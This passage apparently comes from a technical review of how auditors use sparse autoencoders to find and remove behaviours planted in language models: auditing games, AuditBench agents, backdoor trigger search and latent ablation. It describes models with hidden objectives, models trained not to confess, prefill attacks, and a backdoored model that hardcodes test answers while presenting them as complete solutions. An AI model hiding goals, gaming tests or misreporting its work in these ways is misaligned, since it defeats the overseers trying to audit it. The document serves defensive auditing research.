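Each successful team identified the behavior by finding the synthetic documents. Team 1's only researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents most active on it. Auditors interpret a latent by reading the training passages on which it is most active. For one latent, those passages were about errors in reward models.

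Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noting strange behaviors, such as a movie recommendation at the end of an unrelated answer. It found a latent that was active at these abrupt changes of topic and looked at latents with similar decoder directions. One of them led to training examples with scratchpad tags that the experimenters had failed to remove. The team used such a tag in a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack revealed further behaviors. When the team put the behaviors it had collected into a single prompt, the eighth most active latent was one for reward-model errors.

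Team 3 also used prefill attacks. It sampled hundreds of continuations of a supposed private note about what the model should avoid mentioning, and noticed that reward models and an Oxford study kept coming up. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a name that recurred in the synthetic texts found one of the documents.

Team 4 never worked out the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors. It noticed that the model, when asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, answered 8.5 on average. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained each odd behavior separately.

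Team 1 needed 1.5 hours with an SAE and team 3 needed ten without one, but this sixfold difference doesn't measure the SAE's advantage, because the organizers formed team 1 after seeing how fast it was. They had planned only one team with SAEs. When one of its members found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, the organizers made that researcher a separate team. The remaining SAE users took three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs.

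The comparison between teams 3 and 4 is more informative. Team 3 had the weights but, like team 4, only sampled from the model. The main difference in access was the training data, although the teams also differed in their members and their familiarity with Anthropic's models. With one model and four teams, the game can show that each of these routes is possible, but not how often each would work.

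### What the SAE added to a text search

Marks and colleagues later tested whether team 1 had needed the SAE. They used the team's sentence as the query for a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The embeddings came from a small open-source model. The 20th result was a synthetic document, so an auditor reading down the list would have found it quickly. Team 1 had looked at almost 200 latents, partly because it chose to inspect the period at the end of the sentence.

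The search never uses the audited model. So if it finds the documents when given the same sentence, team 1's success doesn't show that the SAE revealed something the model was concealing. The latent may simply have activated on text about AI systems and their behavior.

The SAE compares better with semantic search when the query is an example of the behavior, such as a conversation in which the assistant suggests a recipe with chocolate. Semantic search usually fails on these queries because the text has little in common with documents about reward models, but latents for reward-model errors are active on some of them. These latents are even active on the control token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 of the SAE's one million latents were active on more than 90% of these tokens, few enough for an auditor with no idea what to look for to read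 through in an afternoon. Two of the 83 were latents for reward-model errors.

But this second analysis wasn't blind. The researchers knew which latents they were looking for, and they thought of examining the control token only after seeing one of those latents activate on it. The SAE was also trained on the synthetic documents, which the auditors needed to interpret its latents. If an aim never appears in writing, a latent for it might still form, but the auditor would have no passage that explains it.

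### The SAE tool in AuditBench

*AuditBench* uses thousands of automated runs instead of four teams. Without extra tools, the agent succeeds in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeds in 58.0%. That tool has a helper model write many text fragments for the audited model to complete, and it needs no access to activations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs add little for any of the four methods used to train the models.

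For the SAE tool, the researchers run the audited model on 50 fixed questions, such as what it is optimizing for that users don't know about. At layer 50, they apply an SAE that the company Goodfire trained for the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and take the 50 most active latents at each token. Each latent has a short text label. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes latents whose labels concern syntax or other generic matters, then rates how well the remaining labels at each token fit together. The tool drops tokens that score below 0.4 and gives the agent the rest as a list.

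Relevant latents can get lost at several points. Teams 1 and 2 in the auditing game ran the SAE on prompts they chose, but the agent can't. One *AuditBench* behavior is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A latent that detects such users perfectly would not activate on generic questions about hidden goals, so the agent would never see it. Under the second filter's instructions, Haiku should also reject themes concerning the assistant's communication style. For behaviors such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, the rejected latents may be the ones the agent needs.

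Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluate tools without the agent. In one test, a judge who knows the planted behavior reads each output and decides whether it would point an auditor in the right direction. They find that tools that do well on this test often fail to help the agent, and call this the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap may come from hindsight. A label about programming problems looks like a strong clue to someone who knows that the model cheats on programming tests, but an agent sees it among many other labels and has to guess which matters.

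The other part comes from how agents use their tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use plain text completion, it never did. Agents that received summaries of conversations generated by Petri, another auditing program, questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs where the agent read the summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

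### One clue the agent used and one it missed

Two of the planted behaviors show what can happen after the agent sees a relevant latent. One set of models expresses skepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version trained on synthetic documents and then on examples of not confessing, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool's list contained latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent followed up with questions about AI policy until it noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

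If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in this direction would still occur about one time in 130. That would be good evidence if the model had been chosen in advance, but it is weaker because this one was picked from 56. It was also one of the 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, including the 0.4 threshold. The case is convincing mostly because the labels led to the questions that led to the answer. The auditor also succeeded with other tools, in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that use a helper model to generate prompts, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words.

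In the other planted behavior, when a programming task has no solution, the model writes code that returns the expected answers for the known test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool again produced relevant latents, including one labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never gave the model an impossible task with visible test cases, which would have exposed the cheating.

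In both cases, the dictionary supplied a topic. For regulation, the obvious next step is to ask the model for its opinion. For programming, the agent has to think of a particular form of cheating and construct a task that invites it. The same dictionary, labels and agent succeeded on regulation and failed on programming, apparently because the programming label left the agent with more work to do.

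### The gain over an auditor without the dictionary

An audit that relies on the dictionary succeeds only if a relevant latent exists and is active on the prompts, its label is accurate, the tool displays it, the auditor infers the right hypothesis from it, and the judge accepts the wording. If each of these five conditions independently holds 80% of the time, the auditor names only about 33% of the behaviors this way. A good dictionary could therefore score low because its labels are poor or the auditor is careless.

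A high score can be just as misleading, because the auditor may not have needed the dictionary. The *AuditBench* agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs by chatting. If we gave the same agent an SAE full of random directions and it ignored them, it would still succeed in about 94% of those runs. The fair measure of what a dictionary contributes is the difference it makes to the same auditor:

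$$\Delta = p(\text{auditor with dictionary}) - p(\text{auditor without dictionary})$$

Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, briefing, budget, number of guesses and judge. For the regulation model, $\Delta$ is 8/16 − 1/16, or about 44 percentage points. For animal welfare it can't exceed 6 points, whereas for deference to users, which the agent found in 17 of 64 runs without extra tools, it could reach 73. An average over behaviors therefore depends on how many the auditor could already find, so a report should give the rate without the dictionary for each behavior.

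The gain can be negative. One of the *AuditBench* tools steers the model with a direction meant to make it more honest. This lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models produced false admissions of faults, which the agent pursued. A long list of irrelevant latents could also lower the success rate. The budget in *AuditBench* counts only what the agent writes, so reading the list doesn't use any of it, but every question prompted by a misleading label uses tokens that could have gone to a better question.

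$\Delta$ also depends on the auditor. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools for the game that Marks and colleagues had set their human teams. The agent solved the game in only 13% of its runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel on the same model and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. A more capable auditor might make better use of the latents, or might find the behavior through chat alone, in which case the dictionary would add nothing.

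How researchers plant the behavior matters too. The five tools in *AuditBench* that use the model's internals gave an average gain of 6.7 points over no tool on models that learned the behavior from documents and were then trained on examples of not confessing. On models trained against confession with KTO, a method that explicitly penalizes confessions, the same tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average than no tool.

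A reader of Sheshadri and colleagues' post announcing *AuditBench* found this surprising, since the training had targeted only what the models say in conversation. A possible explanation is that the agent gets leads from the tools but still has to confirm them by talking to the model. The reader considered the results significant evidence against this use of interpretability. Another reader replied that the results are mainly evidence against current methods, because the range of possible methods is very wide.

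One could reasonably object to separating the dictionary from the auditor. The purpose is to find hidden behaviors, and a dictionary whose latents nobody can interpret doesn't help with that, however well they track the trigger. On this view, bad labels and a confusing list are faults of the method, and the hardcoded-tests case is a plain failure.

That is right if the claim is about a complete auditing method, and $\Delta$ accordingly gives no credit for latents that the auditor couldn't use. But the claim is often that a dictionary does or doesn't contain a behavior, and then the reason for a failure matters. If the relevant latent is missing, someone has to train another dictionary, whereas better labels or a better agent might be enough if the latent was on the list and the agent ignored it. Whether an auditor should choose an SAE depends on how $\Delta$ compares with the gain from other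 tools. In the regulation case, the SAE's gain was 44 points, compared with 88 from having a helper model write prompts.

### Finding the trigger of a known response

In some audits, the response is easy to anticipate but the trigger is unknown. A developer may worry that a model will write insecure code under some conditions but not know which ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this half of the naming problem, with an auditor who knows the response, has no prompts that contain the trigger, and tries to identify the trigger from the labels of SAE latents.

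Their simplest method asks which latents would make the response more likely. It runs the model on harmless prompts and computes the loss for the known response, which is high because the model wouldn't normally give it. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the activations at one layer, averaged over the user's tokens and over prompts. Each latent then gets the score

$$a_j = d_j^{\top}\,\bar g$$

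This estimates how the loss would change after a small push to the activations along the latent's decoder direction $d_j$. A push that lowers the loss makes the response more likely. The auditor reads the labels of the latents with the strongest scores and looks for a common theme.

A second method searches for a combination of latents that produces the response. It learns a vector $v$ with one entry per latent, adds $\sum_j v_j d_j$ to the activations, and minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries. The penalty keeps most entries at zero, so the auditor has only a few labels to read.

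Qin and colleagues tried both methods on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and on two settings they considered more realistic.

| Setting | Trigger to find | Known response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Anything related to fruit | A refusal because of a dislike of fruit | Both methods found fruit latents |
| Snow and fruit | Fruit together with snow sports | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | The first method needed two rounds, the second needed one |
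| Astrology | Astrology together with prophetic language | A warning against pseudoscience | Found in a blind test |
| Bananas | A peanut allergy | Advice against eating bananas | Neither method found a peanut latent |
| Moons | Mars | "Phobos and Deimos" | One Mars latent in the first method's top ten, at one of three layers |

In the astrology test, Hua planted the backdoor and Qin looked for the trigger, knowing only the response. The second method narrowed his search to a short list of SAE latents, whose labels included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin then prompted the model with different combinations of these themes and identified the trigger from the combinations that produced the response.

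In the banana example, Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents about an invented discovery that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The second method found vectors that made this model warn about bananas, but none of the top latents concerned peanuts. The same thing happened with the moons of Mars. Steering can therefore produce a response without revealing what normally triggers it.

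Several differences between the settings could explain the contrast. The researchers planted the simple backdoors only in the second half of the network, so that an SAE trained on an earlier layer of the original model would still fit, but they fine-tuned every layer of the banana model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the test with the moons used Llama without any fine-tuning and also failed. Another difference is that the simple backdoors have a fixed response, whereas the banana model can phrase its warning in many ways, so a loss computed on one particular sentence may be a poor target.

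The responses of the simple backdoors also reveal a lot about their triggers. Someone who knows that a model refuses to answer because it doesn't like fruit hardly needs an SAE to guess the trigger, and a warning about pseudoscience suggests astrology. Qin and colleagues regard their positive results as weak evidence partly for this reason, although the first method still found fruit latents from the words "I won't answer" alone. They also note that one could ask the banana model who shouldn't eat bananas. A second auditor with the same models and responses, but no SAE, would have shown how much the latents contributed.

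## Removing the behavior by ablating latents

An auditor can describe a planted behavior correctly without knowing which latents the model uses to produce it. The removal criterion uses ablation to test whether the model depends on given latents to produce the behavior.

The test starts with a set $S$ of latents, which may come from a detection search, an auditor's leads or one of the selection methods described below. The experimenter runs the model on a triggered prompt up to the dictionary's layer and encodes the activation there into latents. They set the latents in $S$ to zero, reconstruct an activation from the rest, and run the remaining layers on it, making the same edit for every new token the model generates. After repeating this for a few hundred prompts, they count how often the planted response still occurs.

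### Replacing the activation or subtracting from it

There are two ways to rebuild the activation. Replacement discards the original and passes on the dictionary's reconstruction without the chosen latents:

$$x_{\text{rep}} = b + \sum_{j \notin S} h_j d_j$$

Subtraction keeps the original and takes away only what the chosen latents contributed:

$$x_{\text{sub}} = x - \sum_{j \in S} h_j d_j$$

The results differ by exactly the reconstruction error, since $x_{\text{sub}} = x_{\text{rep}} + (x - \hat{x})$. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) writes subtraction as the original activation plus the edited reconstruction minus the unedited one, which is equivalent.

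Replacement changes the activation even if $S$ is empty, so the damage it causes can be wrongly attributed to the latents. The following numbers are invented.

| Activation passed to the next layer | Response on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| Original | 95% |
| Full reconstruction, no latents ablated | 40% |
| Reconstruction without the chosen latents | 35% |
| Original minus the chosen latents | 91% |

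An experimenter who compared 95% with 35% would credit the latents with a fall of 60 points, although poor reconstruction caused 55 of them.

Antoun and colleagues, who use replacement, found that when the SAE was trained on text without triggers, reconstruction alone could cut the rate of triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German. They therefore count an ablation only if the model still switches at least half the time with the full reconstruction in place, and they measure the fall from that rate. In one French run that qualified, ablation cut the rate from 82% to 3%.

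Using the full reconstruction as the baseline corrects the arithmetic, but replacement can still exaggerate a latent's importance. Suppose the response occurs whenever some internal signal exceeds 5. The signal is normally 10, and the chosen latents contribute 2 of that. The reconstruction preserves only 6, which is still enough to produce the response. Zeroing the latents in the reconstruction lowers the signal to 4, and the response stops. Subtracting the same latents from the original leaves 8, so the response continues.

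Subtraction avoids this problem, but any part of the behavior that the reconstruction error carries will survive the edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, propose a check that covers the whole dictionary. Their task is to complete sentences in which John gives something to Mary, and their measure $m$ is how strongly GPT-2 Small prefers the right name to the wrong one, averaged over prompts. They replace the activation with its average $\bar{x}$ plus the reconstruction error, which deletes everything the latents carry about the particular prompt:

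$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|m(\bar{x} + x - \hat{x}) - m(\bar{x})|}{|m(x) - m(\bar{x})|}$$

The unedited model has an $m$ of about 3.3. If $m$ were 0.3 with the average activation alone and 0.9 with the error added, the score would be $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$. For a planted behavior, the experimenter could use the response rate as $m$. A low score would mean that the error carries much of the behavior, so ablating latents is unlikely to remove it, whichever latents the experimenter chooses.

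### Zeroing, scaling and pushing

Researchers who describe themselves as suppressing a latent don't always set it to zero. A more general edit multiplies each chosen latent by a factor $\gamma$:

$$x' = x - (1-\gamma)\sum_{j \in S} h_j d_j$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ leaves the latent unchanged, $\gamma = 0$ ablates it, and a negative value reverses its sign. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies this scaling to a vision model and restricts the edit to the parts of the image where the latent matters most. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Zeroing biology latents didn't work, but negative scaling did. When they used many latents at once to cover several topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

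Steering with a negative strength subtracts a fixed amount of $d_j$ whether or not the latent is active. Suppose a latent has an activation of 3.0 on one token and zero on the next. Ablation subtracts $3.0\,d_j$ from the first token's activation vector, and scaling with $\gamma = -2$ subtracts $9.0\,d_j$. Neither changes the second token's vector. Steering at $-9.0$ subtracts $9.0\,d_j$ from both. Only ablation removes exactly what the latent contributed. The other two edits also add an opposing signal, which might stop the response even if the model had never relied on the latent.

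### A removal score

The fall in the response needs to appear alongside what else the ablation changed. Let $r(S)$ be the response rate on triggered prompts with the latents in $S$ ablated, $q(S)$ the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers acceptably, and $a(S)$ its accuracy on a test of general ability. With $\varnothing$ for no ablation, a full removal score has three parts:

$$F(S) = r(\varnothing) - r(S), \qquad Q(S) = q(\varnothing) - q(S), \qquad A(S) = a(\varnothing) - a(S)$$

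A removal is successful when $F$ is large and $Q$ and $A$ are close to zero. The experimenter then computes all three for random sets of comparable latents.

The target for $r(S)$ is the original model's rate $r_0$, so a larger $F$ isn't always better. In Kumar's experiment, $r_0$ was 53%. An ablation that lowered the rate for 2024 from 100% to 53% would undo the training's effect for that year, while one that lowered it to zero would also remove behavior the experimenter never planted.

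In this invented example, the unplanted model never gives the response, and two sets of nine latents both seem to remove it.

| Ablation | Response on triggered prompts | Ordinary prompts answered acceptably | Four-choice ability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 70% |
| Set A | 6% | 96% | 69% |
| Set B | 2% | 31% | 27% |
| Random sets, mean of 20 | 93% | 97% | 70% |

Set B produces the larger fall, but it has broken the model, which now scores little better on the ability test than the 25% it would get by guessing. Most planted responses take some skill, such as writing French, a working database query or plausible flattery. A model that can only repeat commas can't produce them, so a language detector or a judge won't detect the response.

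When the planted response is itself a mistake, an ablation that only damages the model can look like a partial success. Suppose a backdoor makes the model label every positive review as negative. If an ablation reduces the model to guessing between the two labels, the model still gives the attacker's label half the time, and $F$ is 50 points.

Checking that outputs are coherent catches the worst of these cases. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) counts how often an ablation flips a model's answer between "True" and "False", and finds that the output stayed coherent throughout. The effect of ablating the most influential latents peaked at about 96 latents and then declined, because lower-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way. Adding latents to $S$ can therefore weaken a removal, which an experimenter who tries only one set size may miss.

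The random sets have to be comparable to the chosen set in activity as well as size. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 64, a typical latent is active on about one token in a thousand. Nine latents drawn at random would almost always be zero on a given token, so ablating them would usually do nothing, and ablating the chosen latents would have a larger effect simply because they are active more often.

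Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing the selected latents with random ones that activate about as often and as strongly. In one task, a prompt assigns labels to groups of words and Gemma 2 2B has to recall the right label. On prompts the model had answered correctly, ablating nine selected latents by subtraction lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas ablating each of 20 matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. On a copying task with a different SAE, ablating five selected latents left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random sets. Both differences are statistically significant, but only ablating the nine latents came close to removing an ability.

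The number of random sets also limits the strength of the evidence. A chosen set that is no different from 20 random sets would still beat all of them about 1 time in 21. A stronger claim requires more random sets or an assumption about how their effects are distributed.

### Latents shared by many backdoors

The widest test of suppression on planted behaviors comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and scored each latent by its average change in activation:

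$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\text{backdoored}}(x) - h_j^{\text{clean}}(x)\big]$$

Both models process the same text, so any difference must come from the training that planted the backdoor. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers listed the ten latents that changed most. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests (jailbreak), one made it reply with a fixed threat ("watching"), and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five latents appeared on at least two of the lists.

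They then suppressed each of the five in models with these backdoors and with four others. Of the four, one makes the model refuse harmless requests, one makes it give unsafe advice when the context names a certain country, and two make it mislabel the sentiment of a text. The attackers planted one of the sentiment backdoors by training with LoRA and the other by editing the weights directly. The table gives the reduction in the attack's success rate, in percent.

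| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Watching | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Password | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Sentiment, weight edit | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

The zeros for the password backdoor occur because the password restores normal behavior, so a triggered prompt produces no harmful response to suppress.

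Mahmoud and colleagues interpret a large reduction as a sign that the backdoor needs the latent. But they suppress latents by steering with a negative strength rather than by ablation, and they report no random latents for comparison. Three latents each stop the "watching" response almost completely. The backdoor's signal may have to pass through all three, or strong steering in any of many directions may disrupt the model. The table shows that F33881 and F40485 barely affect the same backdoor, which is some evidence against general disruption, but only if the steering strengths were similar. For the weight-edited sentiment backdoor, the best reduction of 42% is no more than guessing between two labels would produce, assuming the attack had nearly always worked before.

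The side effects of this suppression are also unknown. The researchers do report scores on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, but from a different experiment, which suppressed the shared directions during fine-tuning to keep backdoors from forming. This cut the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%, and the MMLU scores of other models hardly changed. However, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored between 23% and 27% with or without the suppression. Guessing gives 25%, so the test couldn't have shown any loss of ability in these two models.

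Even if better controls confirmed every number, the result wouldn't identify which behavior was planted, because suppressing F33881 weakens backdoors for harmful compliance, unsafe advice, refusal and wrong sentiment labels. An auditor who finds that F33881 matters in an unfamiliar model learns that the model may have a backdoor, but not what the backdoor does. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared latents switch the model into whatever mode the attacker trained. If so, the removal criterion would count the same latent as recovering several planted behaviors, although nothing about the latent distinguishes them. To claim that a removal is specific to one behavior, an experimenter should ablate the same latents in models with other planted behaviors and show that those behaviors survive.

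One of their own tests shows what a more specific result might look like. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that pairs the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model then favored Israel in unrelated answers whenever a prompt mentioned 2027. Ablating the five shared latents did not reliably suppress this behavior. Only two latents did so when ablated, and both respond to Hebrew text and content about Israel, so they at least indicate the behavior's subject.

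### Selecting by change or by effect

The latents whose activation changes most between two models may not be the ones that affect the response. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared selection by activation change with selection by attribution, an estimate of each latent's effect on the output. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss on a particular completion with respect to the activation $x$. The attribution of latent $j$ is

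$$\delta_j = -(g \cdot d_j)\,\big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d_j\big)$$

This approximates how much less likely the completion would become if we set the activation's component along $d_j$ to its average value. Testing each latent directly would take a separate run, which is impractical when the SAE has two million latents, as OpenAI's typically do. A single backward pass gives the gradient for all of them.

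Qin and colleagues' score for finding a trigger used only the gradient. Attribution also depends on how far the activation is from its average, so it favors latents that contributed to a completion over latents that only could have. Suppose $g \cdot d$ is −2.0 for latent A, but the activation along $d$ is at its average. Pushing on A could make the completion much more likely, but A played no part in producing it, and its attribution is zero. For latent B, $g \cdot d$ is only −0.5, but the activation is 4.0 above average, so its attribution is 2.0.

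Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried both selection methods on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For attribution, they sampled good and bad completions from the same prompts (35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second) and took the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the good and bad completions. For activation change, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with each latent and had GPT-5 grade the results.

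In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution than by activation change could steer a model toward or away from the behavior, and their average effect was larger. The researchers also plotted the typical range of effects from steering with random latents, so readers can see which effects stand out. Part of attribution's advantage may come from the paired completions rather than the gradient, because selection by activation change compared two models, while attribution compared completions from one.

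A direct test supports using the gradient to predict the effect of ablation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated single latents in four models by subtraction and recorded whether the correct answer became more or less likely. When the likelihood changed, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which learns how a latent's activity and the output vary together across prompts, was right in 17% to 35%. The probe scored this low partly because it read only the last token and often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

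They also give an example, chosen after the main analysis, in which Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that a standard importance score ranked first hardly affected the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 35% to 40%, with an edit only a quarter as large. $F$ needs a sign because an ablation can strengthen a response.

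Attribution doesn't solve the problem of shared latents. The same latent ranked first by attribution in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in one and undesirable validation by 40% in the other, the largest effects they found. It is most active on heated political writing, and steering with it makes a model's answers aggressive and extreme. The latent influences both behaviors, but a reader of its label would not guess that either model had learned to give bad health advice or endorse mistaken beliefs.

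### Backup pathways and borrowed abilities

Ablating a latent can fail to reveal that it matters. Suppose two latents both carry the trigger's signal and the model needs only one of them. Ablating both lowers the response from 95% to 4%, but ablating either alone lowers it only to perhaps 94%, so an experimenter who tests latents one at a time would dismiss both.

The backup may also lie outside the dictionary. The GPT-2 Small circuit that Makelov and colleagues study includes "backup name mover" heads, which are attention heads that copy the right name when the heads that normally do so stop working. If a model has a similar backup for a planted behavior, ablating a latent in the main pathway might change the behavior very little, even though the model normally uses that latent.

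Attention may also have carried a trigger's signal to several positions by the layer where a latent is ablated, so zeroing the latent at the trigger's last token can leave copies elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues ablate latents only at the prompt's final position, and Guo and colleagues ablate them at every position except the first. An unchanged response is much better evidence that the model doesn't need a latent if the experimenter has ablated it at every token and together with other candidates.

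The opposite error is to remove a behavior by removing a general ability it depends on. The Gaperon triggers reuse the model's ordinary French and German, so ablating latents for French output would stop the model from responding in French to the Latin trigger phrase, but the model would also fail when a user asks for a translation into French. The planted link between the phrase and French might still be intact.

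A general test in English would miss this damage, so the ordinary prompts behind $Q$ need to include legitimate requests for the same kind of output as the triggered response, such as translations for Gaperon or safe database queries for Kumar's model. For the Israel-related backdoor, they should include Hebrew text and factual questions about Israel. If the model still handles these prompts but no longer gives the triggered response, the experimenter has reason to think that the ablation disrupted the planted link between trigger and response. If it loses both, the latents are necessary only because they support a general ability that the response requires, such as writing French.

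### Steering as a test of sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a latent is necessary for the response, while steering tests whether it is sufficient to produce the response without the trigger. The experimenter steers on ordinary prompts, with $x' = x + \alpha\,d_j$, and measures how often the response appears at several strengths $\alpha$. Makelov and colleagues instead call a dictionary's reconstructions "sufficient" if the model can still do its task with them in place of the original activations.

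A latent can pass one test and fail the other. Mahmoud and colleagues got these figures by steering in both directions, so the suppression column is only a rough substitute for ablation.

| Latent and backdoor | Reduction when suppressed | Response without the trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| F25828, country | 81% | 0% |
| F40485, sentiment (LoRA) | 4% | 91% |
| F33881, sentiment (LoRA) | 96% | 76% |

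A latent such as F25828 could carry only one of several signals that the country backdoor needs, so that supplying it alone has no effect. Antoun and colleagues could similarly suppress the German trigger by ablation but rarely induce it by steering. F40485 might open a route to the wrong label that the backdoor doesn't normally use, or it might push the model toward the attacker's label on any text. Checking whether amplification changes the label on texts where the attacker's label is correct would help separate these explanations.

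Strong steering can also produce an effect by damaging the model's representation of the prompt. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found four latents in an early layer of Gemma 3 4B that made the model drop an assigned persona and speak as an AI assistant. To check that steering hadn't merely corrupted the persona instruction, they applied it after the persona had replied. Three of the four latents still worked. For a planted behavior, a similar check would be to steer after the model has begun a normal answer.

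The choice of which model to steer also matters. Dupre la Tour and Mossing made a separate aligned model misbehave by steering it with latents they had selected in a misaligned one, which suggests that the aligned model already had the ability. If steering with a candidate latent makes both the original and the planted model give the response, the latent may trigger an ability that predates the planting. If only the planted model gives it, the training probably changed how later layers respond to that latent, which is stronger evidence that the latent is part of the planted link.

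## When the criteria disagree

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single criterion, so they can't show whether ablating the latent that detects a trigger also removes the response. Antoun and colleagues tested detection, ablation and steering on the same two planted triggers. Many of their latents detect a trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them does not change the response.

### The Gaperon experiment

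Both triggers are the Latin phrases that switch Gaperon from English to French or German. Godey, Antoun and colleagues present this family of models in *Gaperon* as a testbed for research on evaluation. The SAE study covers the models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (1B and 8B). The researchers also tried the 24B model, but its SAEs didn't train reliably. German makes up less than 1% of the training text.

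Each dictionary covers one layer and one of three sites: the attention block's output, the MLP block's output, or the residual stream after both blocks have added to it. To find latents for a trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger appended
- 10,000 ordinary requests for a translation into the target language
- 100,000 documents from the pretraining mix, without any that contain a trigger

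They ranked latents by F1, and the ten best with an F1 above 0.05 became the candidates for intervention.

For ablation, they appended the trigger to 100 short English prompts, zeroed all the candidates together, and used a language-identification program to label the language of up to 64 generated tokens. For steering, they left the trigger out, added one candidate's decoder direction at four strengths, and kept the highest rate of French or German across those strengths.

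They report how far ablation lowers the switching rate from its level with the full reconstruction, counting any rise as zero. They treat a run as valid only if the rate with the full reconstruction is at least 50%.

A latent is a "detector" if it has a high F1, and a "causal handle" if ablating it suppresses the switch or steering with it induces the target language. Only a latent that is both counts as a candidate for the trigger's mechanism. The causal handle standard is easier to meet than the removal criterion because steering alone is enough and the researchers didn't measure whether the model keeps its other abilities.

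### A perfect detector with no effect

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8B model, using dictionaries trained on text with extra trigger examples. Each row of the table represents one dictionary.

| Target | Site | Latents, L0 | Best F1 | Best steering | Switch with full reconstruction | Switch after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 131,072, 5 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
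| French | MLP | 32,768, 1 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| French | Residual | 32,768, 1 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| French | Residual | 131,072, 1 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| French | Residual | 32,768, 5 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Invalid |
| German | Attention | 131,072, 5 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| German | Residual | 32,768, 1 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The first attention dictionary has a latent with an F1 of 1.0, but its ablation drop is 0.0 and its steering rate is 0.01. Of the 16 attention and MLP results at this layer, 13 have an F1 of at least 0.99, and none has a drop above 0.04 or a steering rate above 0.02. Every large drop comes from the residual stream.

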